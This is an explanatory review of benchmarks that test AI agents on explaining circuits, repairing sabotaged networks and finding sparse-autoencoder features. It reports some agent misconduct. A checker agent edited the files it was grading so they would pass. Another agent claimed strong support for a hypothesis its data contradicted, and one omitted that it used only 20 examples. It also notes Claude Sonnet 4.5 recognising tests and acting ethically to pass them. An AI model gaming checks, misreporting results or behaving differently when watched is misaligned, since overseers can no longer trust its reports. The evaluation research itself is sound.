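The team swapped two heads' query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, and separately their value and output weights, which determine what it writes. They compared the network's predictions before and after each swap, using 40 prompts per task. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence. For two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ with average $m$, it is

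$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m).$$

The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ averages the effects of the two swaps:

$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right).$$

Here $KQ$ stands for swapping the query and key weights, and $OV$ for swapping the value and output weights. In the IOI circuit, name mover 10.0 is closer to the other name movers than to heads from other clusters, as it should be.

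The silhouette score is a standard measure of the quality of a whole clustering. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its cluster and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other cluster. The head's score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which ranges from −1 to 1. For example, if $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.2, the score is 0.5. The clustering's score is the average over all heads.

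| Task | Random | Expert | Agent, mean | Agent, best | One-shot, mean | One-shot, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Colored Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Entity Tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

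The measure covers attention heads only, which is presumably why Greater-Than is missing: all its heads belong to one cluster.

Both systems beat random clusterings on every task. On average, they score below the experts on every task except Colored Objects, where both systems and the experts score close to zero. The gap is widest on Entity Tracking, the largest circuit, where even the best run scores well below the experts. Some individual runs beat the experts on the smaller tasks, but the best of fifteen runs will always look better than a typical one, and Acronyms has only eight heads to group.

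The experts' own scores are low. On Colored Objects, heads in the same expert cluster are barely more interchangeable than heads in different ones. Either the published clusters for this task are poor or the swap test fails to detect what their members have in common. The second is quite possible, because two heads can do the same job while reading from different directions of the residual stream, and swapping them would then break both. The test can also make heads with different jobs look interchangeable, because swapping two heads that each have little effect on the output changes little.

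When an agent gives a different clustering on each run, a researcher with no expert explanation for comparison could run it several times and use the measure to choose the most coherent result. On four of the five tasks, more coherent clusterings tended to agree better with the experts. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.74 for IOI in GPT-2 Small and between 0.32 and 0.51 for Acronyms, Colored Objects and Entity Tracking, but only 0.03 for IOI in Pythia.

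The measure covers only the groupings, so an agent could sort the heads perfectly, describe every cluster wrongly and still get a perfect score. Memorisation also remains a problem, because a model that recited the published IOI clusters would score 0.21, the same as the experts. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

### Checking the research process

Comparing final answers also does not show how a system reached them. When studying IOI, the agent tested whether a head responded to people or only to grammar, using sentences such as "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to". The one-shot baseline cannot run such tests. Haklay and colleagues consider this an advantage of the agent, but none of their three accuracy scores measures it.

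Chenhao Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, argues that agents can already run the experiments, and that the harder problem is now to review and trust their work. His group's answer is a second agent that checks the first. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe this checker, MechEvalAgent, which inspects the plan, code, data and report of a research project and runs the code. It works through a list of yes/no questions on three subjects:

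- Coherence: whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
- Reproducibility: whether the code runs, and whether a fresh session of the same model gets the same results without seeing the report.
- Generalisability: whether the findings hold for a new network, new data or a related method, with up to three attempts to find a suitable case.

The team tried it on 30 projects. In ten, an agent replicated known work, including the IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and Acronym circuits. In another ten, an agent explored open questions, such as how a network recognises sarcasm. People had written the other ten.

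In the IOI replication, the agent's circuit retained −4.2% of the full network's logit difference, so it slightly favoured the wrong name. The published circuit retains 87%. Yet the agent reported that the results strongly supported the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was repeating a conclusion it remembered from its training data. A judge that ignored the agent's process and compared only its stated conclusion with the published one might have given it full marks.

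The checker found other problems only by inspecting or running the code. In the Acronym project, the agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. In a project on unanswerable questions, ablating the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. The human projects also had faults, such as missing code for experiments in the paper and a notebook that would not open.

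More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These failures are a reason to look more closely, but many would not change a project's conclusion. A project could fail a check for repeated blocks of code or for errors that the agent fixed a few steps later, and the most common consistency failure was missing error bars. The pass criterion was also strict, because the team ran the checker three times and required an item to pass every time.

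Human experts answered the same checklists, and the checker agreed with them more than 80% of the time. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported 51 others that they had missed. When the team stopped it from running the code, or let it read only the report, agreement fell to about 45% on average. The experts averaged 2.2 hours per project, while the checker usually took less than half an hour on the agents' projects and about an hour on the humans' projects.

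The experts in this comparison were three of the paper's authors, and only one reviewed each project, so there is no measure of how often two experts would agree. They gave the checker's assessments more than 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that most of the 51 extra failures were real, but they were rating their own system. In early runs, the checker sometimes edited the files it was supposed to assess so that they would pass, despite instructions not to. The team then restricted the checker's access and tracked changes to the files.

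This check tests whether a conclusion follows from the experiments, so it complements an answer key. It would catch the remembered IOI conclusion, which the data contradicted. It would be less likely to catch a remembered conclusion that fit the data, or an honest mistake such as attributing the S-inhibition heads' function to head 9.9.

### Newer models

Claude Opus 4.1 is several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of the six analyses with a newer model. The closest recent evidence comes from a different task. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten agent systems a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and asked them to search the 131,072 features of a sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2 for the one that best represents it. The agents wrote their own test sentences and had no internet access. The researchers compared each chosen feature with one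 that experts had selected.

The best three agents used Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They scored between 65 and 66 overall, compared with 85.6 for the experts' features. They were good at finding features that respond to the concept and not to similar text, with a top score of 92.9 compared with the experts' 98.9. They were much worse at finding features that make the network write about the concept when amplified, with a top score of 31.5 compared with the experts' 57.8. The agents often designed sensible comparisons but misread the measurements. These results suggest that newer models would still make mistakes in explaining circuits, though the task is too different to predict a score on the six analyses.

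Haklay and colleagues printed the components and roles for all six circuits in their appendix, so a rerun could also involve a model that was trained on the answers. Khan and colleagues built their test, AgenticInterpBench, from semi-synthetic networks instead of published circuits.

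## AI agents asked to explain built-in circuits

Haklay and colleagues found that language models can recite much of the IOI circuit from memory, so in June 2026 Khan and colleagues published AgenticInterpBench, a test that uses much less famous circuits. They took the InterpBench networks, which Gupta and colleagues had trained to implement known programs, and wrote down what each circuit component does. The test set covers 84 networks and 163 components, and leaves out IOI.

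This reduces the risk of memorised answers but doesn't remove it. Gupta and colleagues published the programs online in 2024, with labels linking each component to its part of the program, so a language model may have been trained on them. But the agent isn't told the name of the task, which makes it harder to recall the right program.

### What the agent receives and returns

The test covers only explanation, so the agent doesn't have to find the circuit. It receives a list of the circuit's components, up to five inputs with their correct outputs, and access to the network. For each component, it must return a tag from a fixed list and a short description of the component's role in the task. It must also describe the task as a whole.

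This is the item for frac_prevs, the program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

| Part of the item | Content |
|---|---|
| Circuit (given) | The MLP in layer 0 and head 1.2 |
| Example (given) | "c x a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3 |
| Reference answer for the MLP | Indicator: signals at each position whether the token is "x" |
| Reference answer for head 1.2 | Aggregator: attends over previous positions to compute the fraction |
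| Reference answer for the task | At each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x" |

Khan and colleagues wrote the reference answers by hand. InterpBench comes with a map from the components of each trained network to the variables in its program. For frac_prevs, the map links the MLP to the variable is_x and head 1.2 to the final fraction. The team looked up how the program computes each variable and chose one of five tags:

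| Tag | Component | What it does | Number in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP | Transforms the value at each position separately, into something other than a yes/no signal | 72 |
| Combiner | MLP | Merges two or more earlier signals into one | 33 |
| Indicator | MLP | Detects a property of a single token and outputs a yes/no signal | 15 |
| Aggregator | Attention head | Summarises several positions, for example as a count or a fraction | 32 |
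| Router | Attention head | Copies content from one position to another | 11 |

### How HyVE investigates a circuit

Khan and colleagues also built an agent, HyVE (Hypothesize, Validate, Explain). It is a fixed procedure that a language model follows, writing and running its own Python code along the way. The first three steps deal with one component at a time:

1. Observe. The model plans some measurements, such as recording the component's output for different tokens, then runs them and summarises the results. It may not intervene on the network yet.
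2. Hypothesise. It proposes a role for the component that fits the observation and the example inputs and outputs. It hasn't seen the five tags at this point, so they can't influence the hypothesis.
3. Validate. It designs an intervention, such as ablation or activation patching, and states what should happen if the hypothesis is right. After running the experiment it decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis, and an ambiguous result should count as a refutation. It then goes back to step 2 if necessary, for up to three hypotheses in total.
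4. Classify. Once it has been through every component, it sees the tags, assigns one to each component and writes the descriptions.
5. Summarise. It describes how information flows through the circuit and what task the network performs.

The model can use ready-made functions for common measurements and interventions. If its code fails, it receives the error message and can try again, up to five times.

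In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 studied the MLP in the frac_prevs network. The MLP's output for "x" was about 2.65 away from its output for any other token, while its outputs for the other tokens were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart. Claude hypothesised that the MLP detects "x". It then replaced the MLP's output at an "x" with the output from another token, and did the reverse. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 presumably means that the network behaved exactly as if the token had changed. Claude chose the right tag and correctly described the component and the task.

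When HyVE studies a component, its prompt includes the roles it has already established for the others, and its code can intervene on several components at once. It can therefore discover that one head backs up another, which Haklay and colleagues' agent cannot do because it studies each head separately.

### How the answers are marked

Khan and colleagues scored the tags by exact match and used two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge the descriptions. Each judge gives a description 2 points if it is correct, 1 if it captures the main role but is vague or gets a detail wrong, and 0 if it is wrong. The team then rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1. The judges mark the description of the whole task, however, as either right or wrong.

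When the judges disagree, the lower mark counts, because Khan and colleagues consider it worse to credit a false explanation than to undervalue an incomplete one. One judge accepted 73% of GPT-5.4's task descriptions and the other accepted 67%, but only 63% satisfied both.

Two graduate students marked a sample of 68 component descriptions without knowing which model had written them. Khan and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.83 between the two students, and 0.76 between the lower of the students' marks and the lower of the judges' marks. For task descriptions, the two values were 0.96 and 0.80. The automatic marking is therefore reasonably close to human marking with the same reference answers.

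Both judges are among the models tested, so they might favour their own work. Each accepted slightly more of its own whole-task descriptions than the other judge did. But GPT-5.4 scored its own component descriptions lower than Gemini did (0.48 against 0.58), and both judges ranked the four models in the same order on the whole-task descriptions.

### Tags are easier than descriptions

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with three commercial models and one smaller open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder-30B:

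| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| API cost per circuit | $0.92 | $1.76 | $0.40 | – |

Qwen ran on the team's own hardware, so it has no API cost.

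An agent could get 64% of the 163 tags right by guessing from the component type, which it always knows. Every attention head in the test is an aggregator or a router, and every MLP has one of the other three tags, so calling every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper gives (32 + 72)/163. Qwen's 67% is barely better than that, and Claude's 79% covers about two fifths of the distance from 64% to a perfect score. The scores look better against the simplest guess, which is to answer "mapper" every time and gets 72 tags right, or 44%.

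Repeated runs also suggest that a model can get most of the tags right without understanding the circuit well. Khan and colleagues ran each of the four models three times on 31 of the circuits. Qwen got 75% of the tags right on average, almost the same as Gemini's 76%, but its descriptions were the worst of the four.

A description score can be higher than the share of descriptions that were fully correct, because a partly correct description earns half a mark. Gemini's 0.59 could mean that 59% of its descriptions were correct and the rest wrong, or that only 18% were correct and the rest partly correct.

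A description can be wrong in more ways than a tag, because a tag names only the kind of operation, while a description also has to explain what the component applies it to and how. One agent correctly wrote that head 1.2 in the frac_prevs network collects the "x" signals from earlier positions and turns them into a running fraction. But it also wrote that the head attends more to positions containing "x". The description got half marks because every previous position counts equally in the program.

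That mark may be unfair. Gupta and colleagues trained the network to give the right outputs when activations are swapped, which doesn't force a head to attend exactly as the program does. The trained head might really favour "x" while the network's output is still right. Reference descriptions based on the program can therefore be correct about which component does which job but wrong about how the trained component does it. Gupta and colleagues considered InterpBench unsuitable for evaluating natural-language descriptions of functions. Khan and colleagues added labels that make such a test possible, but the labels still describe the program.

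Other descriptions were wrong. In a network that extracts the unique tokens from a list, one head counts how many times each token has appeared so far. An agent wrote that this head mainly preserves local information at positions containing "c" and occasionally brings in a weak signal from nearby. The agent listed what it had measured but did not explain what the head is for.

### Where the runs go wrong

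To find out which steps go wrong, Khan and colleagues checked the agents' work on 17 components by hand. The hypotheses mostly followed from the agents' own observations. The observations fully supported 16 of 17 hypotheses for each commercial model, but only 7 of 17 for Qwen, which tended to add details it had no evidence for.

The validation plans were weaker. On a scale from 0 to 2, human raters gave GPT-5.4's plans an average of 1.71, Gemini's 1.41, Claude's 1.24 and Qwen's 0.71. A common fault was to test only part of the hypothesis. One agent proposed that head 1.2 reads the "x" signals from earlier positions and outputs their running fraction. It planned to replace the head's output with an average and see how the network's answers changed. This would show that the network depends on the head, but the result would be much the same whether the head weighs all positions equally or favours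 "x", which is the detail that lost the other description half its marks.

The raters agreed much less about plans than about descriptions, with a kappa of 0.37, so small differences between these averages don't mean much.

Almost half of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code ended in an error. Across the models, typical mistakes included mismatched array sizes, misuse of the ready-made functions, and forgetting to allow for the extra token at the start of every input. GPT-5.4 also left more components without a supported hypothesis than the other commercial models did, which Khan and colleagues attribute to its failed code. Claude left the fewest unresolved and had the best tag score. The researchers conclude that reliable validation is the main obstacle for such agents.

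This is plausible, but a comparison of four models can't establish it. GPT-5.4's code failed more often than Qwen's, yet its descriptions were far better. In the repeated runs on 31 circuits, only 64% of Gemini's code ran without an error, but it still had the best component and task descriptions. The agent can also correct its code and try again, so a failed attempt matters less than it might seem. A more direct test would be to repair GPT-5.4's code and see whether its descriptions improve.

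### How much the examples give away

Gemini described 83% of the tasks correctly, although many of its component descriptions were wrong or incomplete. It could do this because it sees examples of the task. If an input of 2, 4, 6 gives 6, 12, 18, the network might be tripling each number or multiplying it by the length of the list, and one example with a list of a different length is enough to show which. HyVE's instructions tell the model to trust the examples if they conflict with its findings about the components. A correct task description is therefore weak evidence that the agent understood the circuit.

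Khan and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to give a model the examples without the network and see how many tasks it can describe. The closest test is a comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which they added in a revised version of the paper. Claude Code matched HyVE's accuracy on task descriptions, and in 4 of 31 cases it never loaded the network, so those answers can't have come from experiments on it.

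Such controls are worth running because access to a network's internals doesn't always help. In a project from Anthropic's fellows programme, agents with tools for reading a model's activations were no better at predicting how prompt edits would change the model's behaviour than agents that read only the transcript.

An agent can also guess the component descriptions from the examples, because the circuits are so small. They average 1.94 components, and the largest has ten. In the many elementwise tasks, such as squaring each number, a single MLP can do the whole computation, so describing the component is almost the same as describing the task. Tan, Maynard and colleagues also found that many of the networks share a circuit. So most of AgenticInterpBench can't test whether an agent can work out how a large number of components work together, which is the hard part of explaining a circuit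 like IOI.

### An addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues therefore also tried HyVE on a circuit from a normally trained language model. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) had studied how Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, adds three numbers when it has to answer immediately. They found that in the first 15 layers, the positions in the prompt don't need to exchange any information about the particular numbers. In the next two layers, attention heads bring the three numbers to the final position, and the later layers compute the sum there. When they restricted the model to this pattern, it still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right.

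That study didn't assign a role to every component, so Khan and colleagues ran their own interventions on 99 sums that the model gets right. They chose ten components, including four that seem to encode the answer but turn out to be unnecessary:

| Component | Reference role | Accuracy when ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Head 16.21 | Brings the first number to the final position | 19% |
| Head 15.13 | Brings the second number | 37% |
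| Head 15.3 | Brings the third number | 75% |
| Head 15.31 | Backup for the third number | 98% (41% if 15.3 is ablated too) |
| Head 16.1 | Second backup for the third number | No drop (12% if 15.3 and 15.31 are ablated too) |
| MLP in layer 20 | Computes something the sum needs, but not the answer itself | 74% |
| MLPs in layers 29 and 31 | Outputs point to the answer, but the model doesn't need them | 100% and 99% |
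| Heads 26.3 and 28.18 | Outputs point to the answer, but the model doesn't need them | 100% each |

Three people marked the descriptions, and the majority decided each mark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got eight of the ten components right and two partly right. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini got one right, two partly right and seven wrong.

The validation step led Claude to correct its explanation of head 16.1. Claude first thought the head was a main carrier of the third number, because the head attends mostly to that number. Ablating the head didn't reduce accuracy, so Claude rejected this hypothesis and proposed that the head was a backup. It then ablated 16.1 together with heads 15.3 and 15.31, and accuracy fell sharply. Wang and colleagues had found the backup name movers in the IOI circuit in a similar way.

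Gemini's result is more surprising, since its descriptions had scored highest on the built-in circuits. Khan and colleagues report that it often treated a sign of the answer in a component's output as proof that the component was producing the answer. The built-in circuits are a poor test of whether an agent avoids this mistake, because their components are there by design and nearly all of them matter. HyVE's standard prompt also states that the listed components are causally relevant to the task. If the team used the same prompt for Llama, it was misleading for four of the ten components.

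Gemini scored well on AgenticInterpBench but not on a natural circuit. Claude's result is evidence that an agent can explain some components of a normally trained model, including backups that don't show up when it ablates them one at a time. But this was only one circuit, for a task whose overall solution is easy to guess, and people had already found the relevant components. Claude got eight right and GPT-5.4 got six, which is too small a difference to show that Claude is better at this kind of work.

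The agents could also have recalled published findings from their training data. Mamidanna and colleagues reported in September 2025 that heads 16.21, 15.13 and 15.3 attend to the first, second and third numbers, and that 26.3 and 28.18 consistently predict the answer. Khan and colleagues argue that leakage is unlikely because this work appeared after the models' reported training cut-offs. But Anthropic has published conflicting dates for Claude, giving January 2026 as the cut-off for training data on its *Claude Sonnet 4.6* page and May 2025 as the end of the public web data in the model's system card.

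Even if Claude had seen the earlier study, that would not explain its whole score. The study names what five of the ten components attend to or predict, so at least three of Claude's eight correct descriptions were of other components. Remembering that 26.3 and 28.18 predict the answer also would not have shown Claude that the model can do without them. A repeat with newer models would be harder to interpret because they may have been trained on Khan and colleagues' paper. It was published in June 2026, the month Anthropic gives as the knowledge cut-off for its current Sonnet and Opus models.

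## Tests whose answer is not a circuit

Someone who understands how a machine works should be able to use that knowledge, for example to repair the machine or predict how often it will fail. Several groups now test people and AI agents on tasks like these. The tests need no reference circuit, so they can be used even when a network has many correct circuits. Their weakness is that people and agents can sometimes do the tasks without understanding much about the network.

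### Repairing a sabotaged network

Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026), in *Bench the Weights*, tested whether AI agents can debug a neural network by reading and editing its weights. They took 42 publicly available trained networks from seven domains, the largest with 230 million parameters, and had an AI agent plant two or three bugs in each. The bugs change at most 3% of the weights and are hard to spot. They resist simple workarounds, but someone who knows what changed can reverse them exactly.

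A second agent, the solver, then gets the damaged network and 25 minutes on an ordinary processor. It may run the network only 50 times and may not use gradients, so it can't simply retrain the network. Nobody tells it that anything is wrong. Its score is the share of the lost performance $P$ that it restores on hidden test data:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{damaged}}}{P_{\text{original}} - P_{\text{damaged}}}.$$

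If the bugs lowered a network's accuracy from 90% to 50% and the solver brought it back to 80%, the solver would have recovered 30 of the 40 lost percentage points, or 75%, which is the minimum recovery for a problem to count as solved.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 19 models tested, recovering 80% on average and solving 30 or 31 of the 42 problems. Most models recovered between 10% and 38%. The time limit strongly affects scores. Google's Gemini 4 Neon recovered 25% under the normal rules and 83% when it had two hours, more than Astra recovered in 25 minutes. A low score may therefore mean that an agent is slow rather than unable to work out what is wrong.

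The agents usually located the bugs, but they often undid a correct edit because it had not yet improved the score. Activation patching has the same difficulty when a behaviour needs two components at once, since restoring only one changes nothing. An agent that knew what the edited weights were supposed to compute would have a reason to keep the edit and look for the other bug. Undoing it suggests the agent was relying on trial and error.

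Repair has advantages as a test. No language model has to judge whether an explanation is close enough, and the solver has no published explanation to recite. The largest original networks are about twice the size of GPT-2 Small, and people trained them for ordinary purposes, unlike the InterpBench networks. However, the original networks are public, so the solver must not be able to download them.

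But an agent can fix a fault without knowing what most of the network does. For example, it might notice that one group of weights is out of proportion to its neighbours and rescale it. Faro and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the faults hard to spot. An AI agent planted them, so the test partly measures how well one agent can hide a fault from another. Faults that arise in training may also look quite different.

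How much the agent knows in advance also affects the result. In *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 5.5 tried to repair a flaw in a network that analyses jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. The least informed agents left an error of 0.33, compared with 0.12 and 0.08 for two better-informed groups. One of those groups knew about the flaw but had to decide which particles counted as very "soft", or low in momentum. The other received the physical rule and only had to write it into the weights, which takes skill but little investigation. The agents also added a new detector ahead of the components that use its signal and left those components unchanged, so a repair can evidently work without restoring the original mechanism.

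*Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) notes that most earlier studies told the agent what to edit. In one of them, editing could remove an obstacle, such as a language model's habit of repeating itself, but could not add an ability the model lacked. The paper itself tests agents on faults in vision networks. One fault requires the agent to match the hidden units of two networks, which is difficult because the order of the units is arbitrary, so unit 5 in one network may correspond to unit 90 in the other. The agents were least reliable on this fault, perhaps the closest of these tasks to working out what each unit does.

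Planted bugs could also improve tests of localisation. Faro and colleagues know exactly which weights changed, while nobody knows a published circuit that precisely. They could therefore score an agent on finding those weights separately from fixing them. However, the answer key would cover only the damage, not how the rest of the network works.

### Predicting accuracy from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, has a much stricter standard. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of tiny networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. As of January 2026, the largest one that ARC's researchers more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters but failed.

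The networks that ARC has studied longest are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They read one number at a time and update a set of hidden neurons after each. A network with $d$ neurons that reads $n$ numbers has $d$ weights for taking in a number, $d^2$ for carrying the neurons' values forward, and $nd$ for turning the final values into a score for each position. The network that ARC could not explain has 16 neurons and reads ten numbers, so it has 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 weights. A network with four neurons that reads three numbers would have 4 + 16 + 12 = 32.

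Hilton takes explaining such a network to mean estimating its accuracy or loss by reasoning from its structure. He calls this a mechanistic estimate, as opposed to one made by running the network on random inputs and counting the correct answers.

An invented network with only two neurons and ten parameters shows the difference. It reads two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. After the first number, its neurons hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$, whose difference is $x_1$. After the second number, they hold

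$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The network chooses position 1 if $h_1$ is larger and position 2 if $h_2$ is larger. For 3 and 5, $h_1$ is 2 and $h_2$ is 0, so it correctly chooses position 1. Whenever the numbers differ, the neuron for the smaller one is positive and the other is zero. The weights are therefore enough to prove, without running the network, that it is always right.

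Training rarely produces such tidy weights. Suppose the weights that carry $x_1$ forward were 1.2 instead of 1, so that the network compared $x_2$ with $1.2x_1$. It would be wrong whenever $x_2$ fell between $x_1$ and $1.2x_1$. If both numbers come from a standard normal distribution and each pair is plotted as a point, all directions from the origin are equally likely. The errors fill two opposite wedges between the line $x_2 = x_1$, at 45°, and the line $x_2 = 1.2x_1$, at about 50.2°. Together they cover 10.4° out of 360°, or 2.9%, so the network's accuracy is 97.1%.

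Here the geometric calculation is exact and takes less computation than sampling. Running the network on 1,000 random pairs would give a similar figure, but with a typical error of about half a percentage point, and reducing that error to a tenth of its size would take 100 times as many runs.

Hilton's practical test compares an estimate's mean squared error with the computing power it uses. ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice about the network, some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same computing power. For the 432-parameter network, Hilton would regard matching sampling as a major research breakthrough. This is hard because each of the 16 neurons can be on or off after each of the ten numbers, so the two wedges become an enormous number of regions in ten-dimensional space.

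He uses a second measure, surprise accounting, to judge whether an explanation is complete. It measures, in bits, how surprising the network's accuracy remains given the explanation. Before any analysis, it is reasonable to expect a network that chooses among ten positions to be right 10% of the time. If it gets 100 answers right in a row, each one carries $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of surprise, or about 332 in total. An explanation should reduce this total, but any coincidence it relies on, such as two weights being exactly opposite, adds surprise of its own. The network is fully understood when the remaining surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

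A fluent description earns no credit under this standard. In AgenticInterpBench, by contrast, an agent gets full marks for saying that a head attends to earlier positions and computes a fraction, and that description would be the same whether the network was right 97% or 100% of the time. Hilton's test distinguishes these cases, and researchers can check an estimate of the network's accuracy by sampling enough inputs.

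A calculation could predict a network's accuracy very well without helping a person understand what the network is doing. A crude estimate can also come close by luck, since 100% is a good guess for any well-trained network, so the test needs many networks and several budgets. The more immediate problem is difficulty, because if every method fails on a network with 432 parameters, researchers can't use the test to choose a method for a language model.

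### Finding a feature for a concept

SAEScientist-Bench comes closer to everyday interpretability research. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each of a network's activation vectors as a sum of a few features, and the agent must find the feature that best represents a given concept. Tan and colleagues chose 20 concepts, including languages, tax filings and clinical symptom reports. The agent can submit up to 64 of its own texts at a time and learn either which features they activate or how strongly they activate particular features it names. It decides when to stop.

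Three scores, averaged with equal weight, determine the result. The first, Rank, measures how prominent the feature is among all the features when the network reads texts about the concept. If $r_f$ is the average rank of the agent's feature and $r_{\text{exp}}$ that of a feature chosen by experts, the score is

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If the experts' feature ranked 10th on average and the agent's ranked 30th, the agent would score 100 × 20/40 = 50. It would score above 100 if its feature were more prominent than the experts'.

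The Activation score measures whether the feature responds to the concept and not to similar material, such as an English text about Portuguese. It is the AUC rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect separation gives 100. For Steering, the researchers add the feature's direction to the network's activations while it generates text, and a language model rates the text's relevance to the concept from 0 to 4. The score is the rating's gain over normal output or over output steered with a random direction of the same length, whichever is higher, as a percentage of the four points.

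| Agent | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The experts' features raised the rating by about 2.3 points out of 4, and Grok's raised it by about 1.3. The agents had little chance to do well on Steering because their tool shows only activations, so they could not try steering with a feature before submitting it. Some of the experts' features came from public steering presets, so people had probably chosen them because they steer well. The gap is real, but a fairer test of the agents' ability would let them try steering before they submit, since it determines a third of their score.

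The Steering score also doesn't measure whether the network still follows its instructions, so a feature that made it write about cats whatever the question would score well. The agents' overall scores closely follow a general index of model ability (a rank correlation of 0.8), so the test may mostly measure a model's general capability.

Even so, the scores depend on what a feature does, so an agent can choose a different feature from the experts and still match or beat them. This isn't possible in test sets that score a circuit by its overlap with a reference circuit.

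### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

Two of the largest interpretability teams now put practical results first. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained why Google DeepMind's team had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Arthur Conmy, who led the work on ACDC, and János Kramár, one of Tracr's developers, are co-authors.

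They were disappointed by how little the ambitious approach had achieved, in their own work and in other people's. Superposition remained unsolved. Sparse autoencoders still reproduced activations with significant error. When researchers ablated a component, other components often compensated, as the backup heads do in the IOI circuit, so the results were hard to interpret. Most techniques also worked poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models acting as agents over long chains of reasoning. Meanwhile, these models had begun to do things worth studying for their own sake, such as recognising when someone is testing them.

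The team uses proxy tasks as a substitute for full understanding. A proxy task is one that researchers can attempt on today's models, that has an objective result, and that stands in for a goal they can't test yet. The team chooses proxy tasks by asking whether success would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

Their main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests because it had become better at recognising them and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that represented the model's awareness of being tested, and when they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this with only a very incomplete idea of what was happening inside the model. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting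 prompts, and sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years, did no better.

Nanda and colleagues had learned to distrust internal measures of progress from their own work on autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. The error fell, but nobody knew what that would make possible. The team learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built from a few of these features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. The same question applies to faithfulness scores for circuits. It isn't clear what a researcher can do with a CMD of 0.03 that was impossible with one of 0.08.

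This view makes most circuit test sets look weak. Nanda and colleagues say that toy models and GPT-2 Small are so far from the best models that a researcher can easily end up studying quirks, and they expect projects in such settings to meet a higher standard. To satisfy them, someone would have to show that methods that recover known circuits also do better on a practical task. In Seth and colleagues' pruning experiment, which came close to testing this, ratings with higher faithfulness tended to preserve less accuracy, though only on one task in one model.

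The team doesn't object to tests with known answers. One of its recommended proxy tasks is to train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether researchers who don't know the goal can discover it. This follows the same reasoning as InterpBench, except that the known answer is a goal instead of a circuit.

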